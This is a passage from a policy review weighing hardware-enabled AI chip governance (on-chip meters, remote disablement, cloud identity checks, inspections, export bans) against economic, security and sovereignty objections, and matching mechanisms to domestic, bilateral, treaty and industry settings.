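CSIS argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the easier it is for foreign competitors to offer alternatives that buyers trust. It cites China's accusations about the H20 as an example. The American chip industry makes a similar argument against mandates.

Most of the economic evidence comes from export controls, not from hardware-enabled mechanisms. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that US controls led to a broad decoupling of American and Chinese supply chains. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion of sales in a single quarter, but also a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Both findings can hold because a company can lose a lot of revenue and still protect its research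 budget. The CSIS study also came too early to cover more than about the first two years of the controls.

A related fear is that restrictions speed up a rival's own production. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2024 that cutting China off from AI chips would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Jiho Yoon and colleagues (2026) used game theory to model export controls. According to Ansari, they found that excessively strict controls can accelerate the rival's innovation, while lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The most effective controls combined calibrated enforcement with manageable compliance costs for companies.

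Stricter enforcement could backfire by helping a rival country's chipmakers. Suppose a smuggled chip costs 1.5 times the normal price, and an equally good domestic one costs twice the normal price. Buyers will prefer the smuggled chip. If tighter enforcement raises its price to 2.5 times normal, they will switch to the domestic maker and help pay for its next factory. This assumes the domestic maker can expand. If it can't get the equipment, the extra demand will mostly raise its prices. It also assumes the rival's government would not have paid for the factory anyway, which is doubtful for China.

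CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how quickly Chinese firms adapted to US export controls. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls aimed to hold Chinese factories to much older technology. The controls failed to prevent this advance, but the phone's release does not show that they caused it.

A governance mechanism would make chips harder to smuggle, which would give a rival of the United States more incentive to build its own. But it might also lead the United States to sell the rival more chips legally, which would weaken that incentive.

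### When less computing does more

Every mechanism that limits or counts computing depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of it. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, calls fixed computing thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between computing and risk keeps changing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and gives DeepSeek as an example.

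*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) makes the same argument, using Tencent's models, including Hunyuan-Large, as evidence. It reports that Chinese developers trained leading models on weaker chips that export controls permitted. But it also reports that major Chinese firms were still getting controlled chips, so their success isn't clear evidence that better software can make up for weaker hardware.

Falling computing requirements could make chip controls much harder to enforce by the time new hardware is deployed. Aarne and colleagues gave a range of five and a half to eight years for developing and spreading a full mechanism. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days today would need about 700 chips for the same period after five and a half years, and 125 after eight. Preventing that capability would then mean policing clusters that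 many universities could afford.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents an economic model which assumes that each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, and that the cost falls once someone has demonstrated the capability. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number a regulator will tolerate.

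Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that regulators can keep lowering the threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly and lower it when a model reached a known level of performance with less computing than earlier models needed. But each cut affects more legitimate users. Ansari cites work by Prateek Puri showing that thresholds low enough to stop attacks using small models would disrupt much academic and commercial AI.

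A better reply is that efficiency gains also help the leading developers, so the newest capabilities will probably still appear first on the largest clusters. The flexHEG proposal accepts that its devices could govern only this frontier. That would still leave time before developers with less computing power caught up. If efficiency doubles every year, a developer limited to 1/32 of the leader's computing power would reach a given capability about five years after the leader. The delay would be shorter if the developer could copy the leader's methods or train on its model's answers.

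Hardware would also close a loophole in reporting rules. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model above the compute threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A rule that covered only released models would miss the large one, but a trustworthy meter on the chips would have counted the compute used to train it.

### Power, attacks and false confidence

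Jai Vipra opposes on-chip controls in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. Vipra begins with the points that the chip market is highly concentrated and that governments expect economic and military advantages from AI. Because there are so few sellers, a country that dislikes the conditions on its chips has few other places to buy them. Ansari also cites Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who warn that countries in the "Compute Desert", which lack AI computing facilities, have little chance of using compute governance to influence AI.

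Supporters answer that several governments could share the keys, or that chips could be limited to producing evidence. But sharing the keys would require the United States to give up some control, and evidence alone can't stop a smuggler.

Nvidia objects that any built-in control gives attackers a new target. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri reply that this depends on the design. They contrast the Clipper chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects iPhone users while blocking unauthorised software. They concede that existing mechanisms need hardening against physical attack, but expect research on this to help AI companies protect their models too, so some of the investment would be useful even if governments never used the chips for enforcement.

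Ansari worries that a government with false confidence in a weak mechanism might neglect better safeguards, and that a law depending on hardware nobody had built would be unenforceable. Ansari therefore recommends funding research on these mechanisms before requiring them by law.

### Which mechanisms suit which agreements

Ansari also matched the 20 mechanisms in the taxonomy to four settings. The table gives the main ones recommended for each.

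| Setting | Best-suited mechanisms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Cloud billing records, customer identity checks, workload classification, workload attestation, compute licensing | Administrative versions are ready or nearly so |
| Deals between two states | Location tracking, remote attestation, remote disablement, export and supply-chain controls | Mixed |
| Multilateral treaties | On-chip meters, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches, inspections, supply-chain controls | Most of the hardware needs research |
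| Industry self-regulation | Cloud billing records, workload attestation, cloud access controls, licensing as company policy | Mostly ready, but voluntary |

Treaties depend most on the least mature mechanisms. A domestic regulator can demand records and punish a company that lies, but a treaty body has no such authority over a state, so it needs evidence that the state could not have faked. However, inspections and supply-chain controls already exist and also suit treaties, so states could sign a less ambitious treaty before the hardware is ready.

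Ansari proposes starting with domestic rules, then adding bilateral deals and finally a treaty, and says nuclear governance developed this way. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons. The mapping also leaves out who would support or oppose each mechanism, which may matter more than technical fit.

### Inspections, cloud checks and plain bans

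A plain export ban needs no new technology, and it denies the buyer all uses of the chip, including any a mechanism might fail to recognise. But it has no effect on a chip once a smuggler has it. Developers and chipmakers can also work around the thresholds that determine which chips are banned. *Where the Chips Fall* says the 2022 rule did not fully account for how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, and that chipmakers could sell chips whose link speed was adjustable after the sale.

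Cloud companies can check customers' identities and already record how many chips each customer rents. Ansari compares them to banks, which have to look for money laundering. A customer could evade the checks by splitting up its work. According to a RAND game-theoretic study that Ansari cites, someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud providers could probably detect such splitting, although this conclusion depends on assumptions about what providers can observe. Detection would be harder if the customer used several providers that didn't share information. Cloud checks also don't cover developers that own their chips.

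Inspections work on chips of any age and don't give anyone the power to switch the chips off. Mauricio Baker, whom Ansari cites, argues that with some preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the nuclear verification that states have managed. But unlike nuclear material, chips don't emit radiation that border guards can detect, and inspectors need the host's consent.

Chatham House recommends combining several kinds of control, including computing thresholds, limits on how people use finished models, and identity checks in the cloud. Evading all of them would be harder than evading one. Hardware mechanisms would add most on smuggled chips and in states that refuse intrusive inspections, where the alternatives are weakest, but the owners of those chips would also try hardest to break the mechanisms.

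### Disagreements that better evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Laboratories could measure what it costs to unlock a chip. Economists could compare sales of governed and ungoverned chips in similar markets, and researchers can track how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. It is harder to determine whether strict controls speed up Chinese production, because nobody can observe what China would have built without them.

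Other disputes are about who should have power over whom. An American official and an Indian one could agree on every estimate of cost, security and algorithmic progress, and still disagree about whether the US government should be able to shut down chips in India. Better engineering would not resolve that disagreement and could intensify it, because a chip that nobody could tamper with would leave its owner no way to escape a rule they considered unjust.
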